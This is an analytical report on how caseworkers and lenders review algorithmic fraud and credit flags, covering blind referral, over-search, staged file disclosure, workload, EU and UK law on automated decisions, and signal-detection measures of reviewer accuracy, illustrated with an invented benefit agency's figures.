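Suppose the invented agency tells its staff that a model picks some of their files and the rest are picked at random. Each file arrives without a label, in no particular order. The reviewer makes the same five checks on every file, then records a finding, the evidence for it and anything still unexplained. The system saves the entry so that nobody can change it later.

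The screen then shows how the file was selected. For a flagged file, it also shows the facts behind the flag and how often such flags are right. For example, a reviewer who has cleared a claim may now learn that the model flagged it because the declared wages don't match tax records. The reviewer asks for payslips, the only check the mismatch requires, and closes the file if the payslips match the claim.

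Telling the reviewer what a flag was about can also protect the claimant. If the reviewer had recorded an undated form as a problem and then learned that the flag was about wages, they could see that the missing date doesn't confirm the flag. The agency can ask the claimant to date the form without recording the flag as correct.

The earlier assumptions give a rough estimate of the gain. After five checks, 36 wrong claims and 877 correct ones show no sign of error. If every flag came with a reason that led to a check as accurate as the payslip check, the extra check would find half of the 36 wrong claims and wrongly implicate 2% of the 877 correct ones.

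| Procedure | Wrong claims found | Spurious findings |
|---|---|---|
| Five blind checks | 144 | 93 |
| Five blind checks, then one check based on the reason | 162 | 111 |
| Twenty miscellaneous checks | 171 | 322 |

A reviewer who is told the reason finds two-thirds of the extra wrong claims that 20 checks would find, and makes less than a tenth of the extra spurious findings. Real reasons will often be vaguer than a wage discrepancy. If the disclosed reason is only that the claimant moved recently, there may be nothing useful to check, and the reviewer should leave the first finding unchanged.

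The reviewer may change the finding after seeing the score, but has to name the new evidence. Otherwise a reviewer who had cleared a claim could see a high score, worry about blame, and reverse the decision on the score alone. The system keeps both the original and revised findings, so a manager can see whether reviewers who change their minds nearly always do so against the claimant.

The agency should also reveal the selection to reviewers whatever they first decided. If it did so only after they had cleared a file, they could change their decision only against the claimant. Revealing it only after an adverse finding would allow changes only in the claimant's favor and would leave the model's useful leads unused.

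The record then contains what the claimant needs for an appeal: what the reviewer found without the model, why the model selected the case, and what changed afterwards. Reviewers who keep seeing cases selected for the same poor reason can also report it to the team that runs the model. DWP's reviewers can't do this.

All this takes time, and the average advance is less than £600. For small or urgent payments, the agency could let reviewers decide without knowing whether the model flagged the case, then tell them afterwards for a random sample so that they still learn how the model goes wrong. For a decision that could cost a family its income, the agency could give the two stages to different people. The second reviewer would see the flag and its reasons only after the first had recorded a finding, and would have no earlier opinion of their own to defend.

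## Setting the rules and working conditions of an investigation

The caseworker who suspected an undeclared partner kept opening records because the agency had set no stopping point. Hiding the model's score would not have changed that. An agency can limit such a search with rules about what investigators look for and where, but the rules work only if reviewers have the time and authority to clear people.

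| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the question the flag raises | Treating any irregularity as confirmation | Staff may overlook a fault of another kind |
| List the records staff may open | Moving from record to record until something turns up | Evidence in an unlisted record stays hidden |
| Make the same checks on every file | Searching some groups harder than others | Some checks won't suit the case |
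| Set a stopping point | Taking a clean file as a sign of well-hidden fraud | More checks would have exposed some fraud |
| Look for innocent explanations | Counting an ambiguous fact fully against the claimant | Each finding takes longer, and staff will believe some liars |
| Have someone else decide | Investigators defending their own suspicions | A second person has to read the file |

Nobody seems to have tested these rules in a trial with benefit investigators. The case for them rests on the arithmetic of repeated checks, experiments in other fields, and what went wrong at agencies that didn't have them.

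### Limiting the search

A good question names a fact that a record can settle, such as whether the declared wages match the payslips. A question like "Is this claimant hiding something?" could justify opening any record. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* draws a similar distinction between a flag for a specific error, which a reviewer can check directly, and a risk score, which leaves staff looking for problems that may not exist. Its simulation assumes that checking a specific flag takes five minutes and that 80% of flags are right, so staff spend about six minutes per real error. At the invented agency, even a 10-minute review of each flagged file would take 64 minutes per wrong claim. Both figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements, and most of the gap between them comes from the difference in how often the flags are right.

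If the system gives no reasons for a flag, nobody can write a specific question for the investigation, and the agency has to use a standard set of checks instead. Staff who find an unrelated mistake, such as an unreported pay rise, can correct the payment and still record that the answer to the original question was no.

The list of permitted records needs an exception for unusual cases. An investigator who wants to open another record could explain in writing how it bears on the question, and a supervisor could agree or refuse. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025), warns that asking someone for more information can affect them significantly. But the authority also expects reviewers to consider relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The list should therefore limit which records staff can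 search for faults without limiting what claimants can offer in their own defence.

Making the same checks on every file also lets an agency compare flagged files with control cases. Uniform checks don't guarantee fairness, since DUO's written instructions sent staff towards students who lived near their parents. Fixed steps can also leave the reviewer with nothing to decide. Drouen and colleagues describe a Dutch organisation that abandoned fixed steps so that its staff could use their judgement. Some organisations told the researchers that automating the steps may even be fairer if staff have no discretion. A reasonable compromise is to fix which checks staff make and let them judge what the results mean.

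At the invented agency, stopping after five checks instead of 20 would spare about eight innocent people a false finding for each extra wrong claim missed. If the missed claims were likely to include large frauds, the agency might reasonably choose more checks, but it would decide this in advance for every file instead of leaving the decision to whoever finds a clean file suspicious. A closed file should also stay closed until relevant new information arrives, so that nobody remains under scrutiny for years, as people on the Dutch tax administration's monitoring list did.

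Before recording a finding, the investigator can write down the most likely innocent explanation and look for a record that would support it. If the monthly £150 is a half-brother repaying a loan, an older bank statement may show the claimant sending him the money. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives simpler examples, such as an amount that looks suspiciously large because of a misplaced comma, or an address that is missing because it is protected. Rassin's experiment on alternative suspects suggests that investigators need such a prompt, but it did not test whether one would work.

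An investigator who has spent an hour building a case may be reluctant to drop it, which is a reason to have someone else decide. But a second person doesn't automatically help. Skitka's students made as many errors in pairs as alone, and Dutch debt collection staff mistook a box ticked by default for a colleague's conclusion. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub in the United States, says that the officers who hear benefit appeals often defer to the algorithm. The person deciding therefore needs to see the evidence before the investigator's conclusion. They also need to know how many checks the investigator made, because one hit in 20 checks is much weaker evidence than a hit on the only check.

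### Releasing the file in stages

*Context Management Toolbox* (2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that controls what a forensic examiner sees and when. The examiner first studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, without seeing the suspect's print. The examiner records what the trace shows, with a level of confidence, and only then compares it with the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the first analysis afterwards, but only within limits. Without these rules, an examiner who had noticed a feature in the suspect's print could easily start to see it in the smudge.

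Dror and Kukucka introduced an expanded version for all kinds of forensic decisions in 2021. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, it helps examiners decide what information to consider, and in what order, based on how strongly each item could bias them and how objective and relevant it is.

A benefit agency could apply the same criteria. If the question is about wages, the investigator would first see payslips and tax records, which are fairly objective and directly relevant. They would see a note about an old sanction last, or not at all, because it is barely relevant to this month's wages and could influence how they read everything else, much as the biographies did in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

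The case for releasing files in stages in benefit work rests only on an analogy with fingerprint examination, and the analogy is imperfect. A fingerprint examiner usually gets a trace that somebody else collected, whereas a benefit investigator chooses which evidence to collect, and over-search begins with that choice. Releasing a file in stages controls what influences the investigator's reading of it, but not how many records the investigator opens. It also takes work, because although software could put standard documents in order, somebody would have to read the letters and case notes first to decide where they belong.

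### Ten minutes or an hour per file

The Dutch data protection authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, calls for manageable workloads and genuine authority to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), notes that time pressure or an unclear system can affect a decision. The March draft gives no ideal number of minutes for a review because the right amount depends on the context.

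Suppose the invented agency receives its 1,150 flagged files every month, and each caseworker has 120 hours a month to review them. At 10 minutes a file, the work takes 192 hours, or less than two caseworkers' time. At 60 minutes a file, it takes 1,150 hours, or nearly ten caseworkers' time.

Whether the extra eight caseworkers are worth paying for depends on how they spend the hour. We assume that 10 minutes is enough for five checks and an hour is enough for 20. The agency could also spend 10 minutes on every file and another 50 minutes only on the 237 files with a finding, to look for an innocent explanation and talk to the claimant. The last row of the table shows the results if this follow-up clears 80% of the spurious findings and mistakenly drops 5% of the correct ones.

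| Review | Hours | Caseworkers | Wrong claims found | Spurious findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, five checks | 192 | 1.6 | 144 | 93 |
| 60 minutes, 20 checks | 1,150 | 9.6 | 171 | 322 |
| 10 minutes, then 50 more if there is a finding | 389 | 3.2 | 137 | 19 |

The follow-up arrangement takes a third as long as the hour-long search. It misses 34 more wrong claims but leaves 303 fewer innocent people with a finding against them. The 80% clearance rate is a guess, but even if the follow-up cleared only half of the spurious findings, about 47 would remain, compared with 93 after the short review alone.

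Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to count the cost of oversight before they adopt an AI system, since that cost will probably offset some of the savings they hope for. They also suggest that agencies consider deciding in the claimant's favour when they can't review cases in time. At the invented agency, that would mean paying 180 wrong claims along with 970 correct ones. Without such a rule, the staff shortage would harm the people who made the 970 correct claims.

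### Authority, targets and blame

Reviewers with enough time may still be afraid to disagree with the system. In Polish job centres, staff could correct an algorithm's profile of an unemployed person, but they were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes this to fear of punishment, citing the case from *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). A low correction rate could also mean that most profiles needed no correction, but the trainer's warning makes the authority's explanation credible.

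Staff had to justify overriding a flag but not upholding one, which was part of the problem. An agency could ask for a short reason in both cases and check a random sample of each. If managers look only at overrides that turned out badly, upholding the flag is always safer for the reviewer. The Dutch draft recommends that agencies check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes, and acknowledges that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm.

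Reviewers also need the practical means to disagree. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance refers to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to spell out whether staff may overrule a result entirely or only adjust it by a certain margin. They also want staff to see the raw data that a claimant entered as well as the system's interpretation, since a reviewer who sees only "income inconsistent" won't discover that the claimant misplaced a comma.

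A target for findings can force even perfect reviewers to make errors. If managers at the invented agency expected findings in 30% of flagged files, staff would have to report 345 findings from files with only 180 wrong claims, so at least 165 findings would be false. The effect of a daily quota of files is harder to predict, because a hurried reviewer might uphold or dismiss flags depending on which takes less time.

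Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that it is less clear what reviewers' training should include. Most of the Dutch organisations that Drouen and colleagues surveyed offered online modules. In its draft, the Dutch authority suggests teaching reviewers how often the algorithm is wrong, which inputs matter most to it and which groups it may flag more often. Where a decision requires so much specialist knowledge that nobody can also master the algorithm, the authority suggests pairing reviewers with colleagues who understand it.

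### Keeping reviewers in practice

Trained reviewers can lose their skill if they mostly confirm what a machine tells them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and repeatedly ask for approval. It argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to do it well, and recommends rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skill in the underlying task.

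The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced an AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. If lost skill caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found them. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. The study is a reason to worry about skill loss, but it does not reliably show how much skill was lost.

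Experiments suggest that how people use an AI matters more than whether they have one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse than others once the AI was removed. This may be because weaker puzzle-solvers asked for help more often, but later performance was more closely related to how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback could reduce how much thinking people handed over to a language model.

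The risk is therefore greatest for fraud reviewers who agree with nearly every flag. A reviewer who carefully clears five files out of six uses judgement all day. An agency can give reviewers who rarely disagree practice by having them decide some cases without the system. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), while a worker is less accurate than the AI, involving them makes results worse in the short term but builds the skill needed when the AI fails. A benefit agency that wants people to catch false flags needs that skill every day.

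### Asking the claimant first

The claimant often knows more about the facts than even a skilled reviewer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that matches records across databases, where recipients are better placed than staff to notice that a record isn't theirs. An agency that asks the recipient before it makes a finding can learn of the mismatch in one phone call instead of on appeal.

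The claimant can only help if the question is specific, such as "Who sends you £150 on the first of each month, and what is it for?" Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that benefit notices are often so vague that people don't know what they have to prove, and that getting an explanation can take several visits or hours on the phone. In 2026 the Dutch authority drafted separate guidance on explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the authority regards an explanation as a way for people to check the data, give their own view and challenge the decision. Claimants need the same information when a person makes the decision.

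Asking first gives a dishonest claimant time to invent a story. The agency can reduce that risk by obtaining the relevant bank statements before it asks and checking the answer against them.

The agency also has to decide how to treat people who don't reply. Suppose it writes to all 237 people with a finding, and three in ten don't reply because they have moved, can't follow the letter or are frightened of it. If the agency treated silence as an admission, about 28 of the 93 innocent people would be left with a finding against them, and follow-up could clear at most 70% of the innocent people, not the 80% assumed in the table. A second letter or a phone call would reach some of those who didn't reply, and the agency could keep paying them while it tried to contact them.

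## What the law requires of the human reviewer

An agency can choose most of its reviewers' working conditions, but the law sets some. European law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person really took part in it, so an agency that gives its reviewers too little time or authority may break the law as well as make mistakes.

### Why a token review doesn't count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances or reliability. A fraud score is therefore profiling. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application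 as an example of a restricted decision.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

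In the Dutch data protection authority's view, a decision is still "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee simply approves whatever the computer recommends. Its advice to the government on automated selection, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), includes an example in which the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, and the official handling the case doesn't know exactly how the selection rule works. The authority regards this as a fully automated decision.

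Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) says that reviewers must have all the relevant information, including anything the person affected can add, and be able to consider individual circumstances. They also need enough training to understand in outline how the tool selects cases, and they must be able and willing to go against it. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear system can weaken a review so much that the decision counts as solely automated.

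If the authority is right, automation bias can make a decision unlawful. This would be hard to prove from a single file, because a reviewer who agrees with the system may have good reasons. A pattern across many files would be stronger evidence. If reviewers at the hypothetical agency upheld 95% of its 1,150 flags, they would uphold more than 900 false ones, and the agency would struggle to argue that they were checking the flags.

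### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some data she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

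The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing the score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

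The judges also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The ruling puts the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA. It also means that SCHUFA may produce such scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the obvious candidate, a German statute that regulates how lenders use scores but not how companies produce them.

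The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

A lender therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a loan officer sign every refusal. If the officers refuse nearly everybody with a low score, the score may still be the real decision. The judgment gives no percentage at which this happens. It concerned a score that one company sold to others, so the argument about the gap is weaker for a benefit agency that runs its own model and could explain it. An agency whose reviewers clear five flags out of six also differs greatly from the banks in this case, since its flags don't determine the outcome.

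### When an agency may select people for checks

In 2024 the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked whether the tax administration needed new legislation to process tax returns automatically. In its reply, which is the 2024 advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a special law if they meet five conditions:

1. They have investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
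2. They check periodically whether the selection discriminates anyway.
3. Selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. Selection has no other significant consequences automatically.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

Much depends on which consequences are significant. The authority stresses that this varies from case to case, but it gives some guidance.

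| Consequence of being selected | Significant? |
|---|---|
| A request for more information | Not normally |
| A foreseeable routine check | Not normally |
| A check of the whole tax return, not just the entry that triggered it | Not normally, unless it happens year after year |
| Repeated intrusive investigations because of one old selection | Probably |
| A risk label that the agency shares with other public bodies | Probably |

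The authority also thinks that a higher chance of being caught in a mistake is not significant in itself. Anyone who applies for money can expect checks, and a correct decision under the law gives them the same treatment as anyone else. This reasoning works for real mistakes but not for spurious findings. In the earlier calculation, 20 miscellaneous checks produced a misleading hit in a third of correct files. A claimant could argue that the flag had raised their chance of being falsely accused, and the authority accepts that a higher chance of serious consequences can be significant.

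Article 22 therefore only partly protects people from over-search. On the authority's reading, it allows an agency to examine a flagged file thoroughly once, but not to keep people under scrutiny for years, as the Dutch tax administration did with its monitoring list. The GDPR's general principles may help more. They limit an organisation to data that are relevant and necessary for a specified purpose, which is a good legal argument for listing the records investigators may open.

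The condition about human intervention is hard to meet with blind referral. Under the 2024 advice, the official should check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of the person concerned, but a reviewer who never learns that a model picked the file can't do that. Showing the reviewer the reason for the selection after a first blind assessment would solve the problem, as long as the reviewer could still change the outcome.

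The agency must also tell the person why it selected them, no later than when it announces its decision. A law could allow a vaguer explanation where details would help fraudsters, but the authority knew of no Dutch law that had validly done so.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens then asked the tax administration about its selection tools and reported the answers in its August 2025 letter. More than 100 tools were in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The administration reported some human intervention for over three-quarters and none for almost 15%. It did not know whether the rest had any. The authority told the administration to find out whether the intervention was meaningful.

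The administration had based the selection criteria for 40% of the tools on general experience and for fewer than 10% on statistical analysis. For almost 15%, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. Staff had tested very few tools for bias. These figures are rough because departments seem to have interpreted the questions differently, but they suggest that, for most of its tools, the administration could not have shown that it met even the first condition.

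The authority does not accept experience as a justification for treating people differently. It wants evidence that a selection tool finds more violations than random checks would. It also warned about criteria that repeatedly select the same people. In one court case, the system selected a woman's return because the administration had corrected an earlier one and because her deductions for care costs were high for her income. A chronically ill person on a low income might meet both criteria every year. The authority asked for a plan to review all the tools by 1 December 2025.

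### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits or assess their creditworthiness. The credit entry exempts tools for detecting financial fraud, so a lender's fraud alerts may fall outside it.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names and describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

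Agencies and lenders that use the systems ("deployers" in the Act) have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission's *Article 26*).

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between provider and deployer as asymmetric. Under Article 14, the provider must make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the deployer sets their quotas and decides how long they have for each file. For example, an agency could give its staff two minutes to read each case even if the software company puts a warning on the screen.

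Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, since learning about it only partly protected Skitka's students. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no test of whether reviewers catch errors. It also doesn't specifically address over-search, and a reviewer could be fully aware of automation bias and still spend ten hours going through a flagged file. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for benefits or credit.

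None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. For systems in Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

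Systems already in use on the starting date may have longer to comply. SAIG's *Tijdlijn EU AI-verordening deadlines*, a guide written before the EU adopted the change, explains that they are generally exempt until somebody substantially modifies them. It gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for those that public authorities use. A benefit agency that introduces a model in early 2027 and does not substantially modify it might therefore not have to comply with Article 14 until 2030, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies from the first day.

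### Asking a lender for a person

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives EU borrowers a right to request human intervention that covers more decisions than Article 22. They can use it whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. National laws had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

Under Article 22, a lender can argue that a decision was not solely automated because a loan officer took part in it. That argument doesn't help the lender under the directive, which gives the consumer rights whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an officer read the whole file. The consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated part, give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

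The explanation matters because an applicant who knows what counted against them can give the reviewer a fact the model lacked. Such facts helped people most in the lending experiments. But the right applies only on request, so it doesn't help people who accept a refusal without asking. It also doesn't guarantee that the second decision will be better than the first.

### Britain and Washington State

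Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Merely signing off at the end of an automated process is therefore unlikely to count.

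The Act defines human involvement more strictly than the old wording did, but allows more decisions to be made without it. It removes the general ban, so an organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes this as a change to permission with safeguards.

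The main exception is for sensitive data, such as health data. A fully automated decision can use such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision has a legal or contractual basis and also serves a substantial public interest. It would therefore be much harder to fully automate refusals of a disability benefit than refusals of a loan.

Britain's test for meaningful human involvement may change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring that human involvement in a certain kind of case is or isn't meaningful. These regulations could set a useful minimum, such as access to the original documents, or they could declare a quick glance sufficient.

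The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states have rules for particular technologies. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that lets state and local agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances, provided that high-impact decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". The law requires reviewers to have training and the authority to change the decision. This short definition is a useful model, although the law does not cover ordinary fraud scores.

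### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do more harm than good. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned risk scores in American criminal justice and the child protection tool in Allegheny County.

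The policies rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. When they mentioned research on how people use algorithms, it was usually to raise concerns, particularly that people rely on them too much. Green concludes from that research that people can't reliably do what the policies require.

Green thinks a review rule that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it legitimises systems that governments should not be using. Instead of defending an unreliable model, an agency can point to the employee who makes the final decision. When the model fails, the agency and the software company can blame that employee. At the invented agency, the caseworker's name would be on each wrongful refusal, although managers had chosen a model with 16% precision and allowed ten minutes per file.

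Green would require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to use for an important decision. Even with a human reviewer, the agency could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights, was poorly suited to the decision or was untrustworthy. It would also need evidence that its reviewers could do their job and that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would then publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

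### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that people value being able to appeal to a person, whether or not that person makes fewer mistakes. Green partly agrees, citing research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. A claimant accused of hiding a partner may reasonably want to explain the £150 to someone who can understand the explanation and act on it.

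This is a good argument for the right to human intervention after a decision, but a weaker one for having an employee check every flag beforehand, because the claimant may never speak to that employee or know about the check. It also holds only if the person who hears the appeal is free to change the result. Otherwise the claimant gets only the appearance of a hearing, which is the false reassurance Green objects to.

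Another reply to Green's proposal is that review sometimes works, as it seems to have done for Colorado's child protection teams and some lenders. These results count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they are compatible with the proposal, since an agency with evidence like Colorado's could use it to justify its system. Agencies that assume their reviewers will do as well in much worse conditions would have trouble justifying theirs.

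The law has also changed since Green's survey. The AI Act will require reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, and the Dutch authority will not accept a reviewer who has no time or doesn't understand the tool. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder to shift blame. SCHUFA had argued that its customers made the decisions, much as an agency might say its caseworkers do, but the CJEU still held the company responsible for the score.

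These rules address Green's complaint about token reviewers better than the complaint about evidence. An agency has to show that its reviewers are able to correct the system, but not that they do. The Dutch authority comes closest to requiring that evidence when it asks the tax administration to prove that its selection beats random checks. But that comparison, like Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check, tests the tool and not the people who review its flags.

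## Measuring whether review removes errors

Most agencies can say how often their reviewers override the model, how often they confirm a flag and how many claimants appeal. These figures are easy to collect, but all of them can look good even when review is failing to remove errors.

### What override and confirmation rates hide

A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that staff approve whatever it flags. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate. If staff never override a model that makes mistakes, they aren't reviewing it, even if the official procedure requires review.

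Even when the override rate matches the model's error rate, reviewers may not be telling correct claims from wrong ones. Suppose one reviewer goes through the invented agency's 1,150 flagged files and clears exactly the 970 correct claims, while a colleague clears 970 files at random. Both override 84% of the flags, the same as the model's error rate, but the colleague has cleared about 152 wrong claims and upheld the flags on about 152 correct ones.

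A high confirmation rate is just as ambiguous, since it may come from a good model or from over-search. The number of appeals is also hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not appeal because they don't know the procedure or fear that appealing will count against them.

Better measures compare reviewers' decisions with the truth about each claim, which takes extra work to establish. The table assumes, as before, that five checks find 80% of wrong claims and 20 checks find 95%.

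| Measure | Five checks | Twenty checks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false flags cleared | 90% | 67% |
| Share of true flags wrongly cleared | 20% | 5% |
| Share of findings that survive an accurate re-examination | 61% | 35% |

An agency that published only the share of false flags its reviewers cleared could reach 100% by clearing everyone, so it also needs to publish the share of true flags they wrongly cleared.

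The share of findings that survive matters most to people who have a finding against them. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for re-examining a random sample of findings, because appeals depend on who complains. After five checks, 93 of the agency's 237 findings are spurious. If only a fifth of those 93 claimants appealed and won, and no other claimants did, the agency would overturn 8% of its findings, even though 39% were spurious.

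### Sensitivity and threshold

Two reviewers can make different mistakes because one is better at detecting errors or because one needs more evidence before reporting them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect the system's errors, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the evidence they perceive.

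When staff review flagged claims, the errors they need to detect are correct claims that were flagged. Each file gives the reviewer some impression that the claim is correct, and this impression is usually stronger for correct claims than for wrong ones. Signal detection theory represents the strength of these impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of claim. The reviewer clears a file if the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves, and c is the position of the threshold.

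Benk and Miller (2026) give the standard formulas in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. H is the share of false flags that reviewers clear, and F is the share of true flags they wrongly clear. Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means fewer mistakes of both kinds. A higher c means the reviewer requires more evidence of innocence before clearing anyone. The last row of the next table shows the procedure described earlier, in which staff make one extra check based on the reason for the flag.

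| Procedure | False flags cleared | True flags wrongly cleared | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five checks | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Twenty checks | 67% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Five checks, then one relevant check | 89% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.0 |

In these invented figures, the 15 extra checks make staff no better at telling wrong claims from correct ones. Staff catch more wrong claims only because they clear fewer people. The single relevant check does make them better at telling the two apart.

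The distinction affects what an agency should do about bad results. If sensitivity is low, reviewers probably need better documents, more time or more training. If they can tell the claims apart but their threshold is too high, the agency would do better to look at their targets, their fear of blame and the rules on when to stop searching.

Benk and Miller found that an AI's recommendations can change people's threshold for a decision without changing their overall accuracy. They asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and some had no AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. People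 who got only the tools had about the same threshold as those without AI. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the threshold.

Word puzzles differ greatly from benefit files, but the result shows how an agency that tracked only accuracy could overlook a rise in false accusations if a fall in missed errors offset it.

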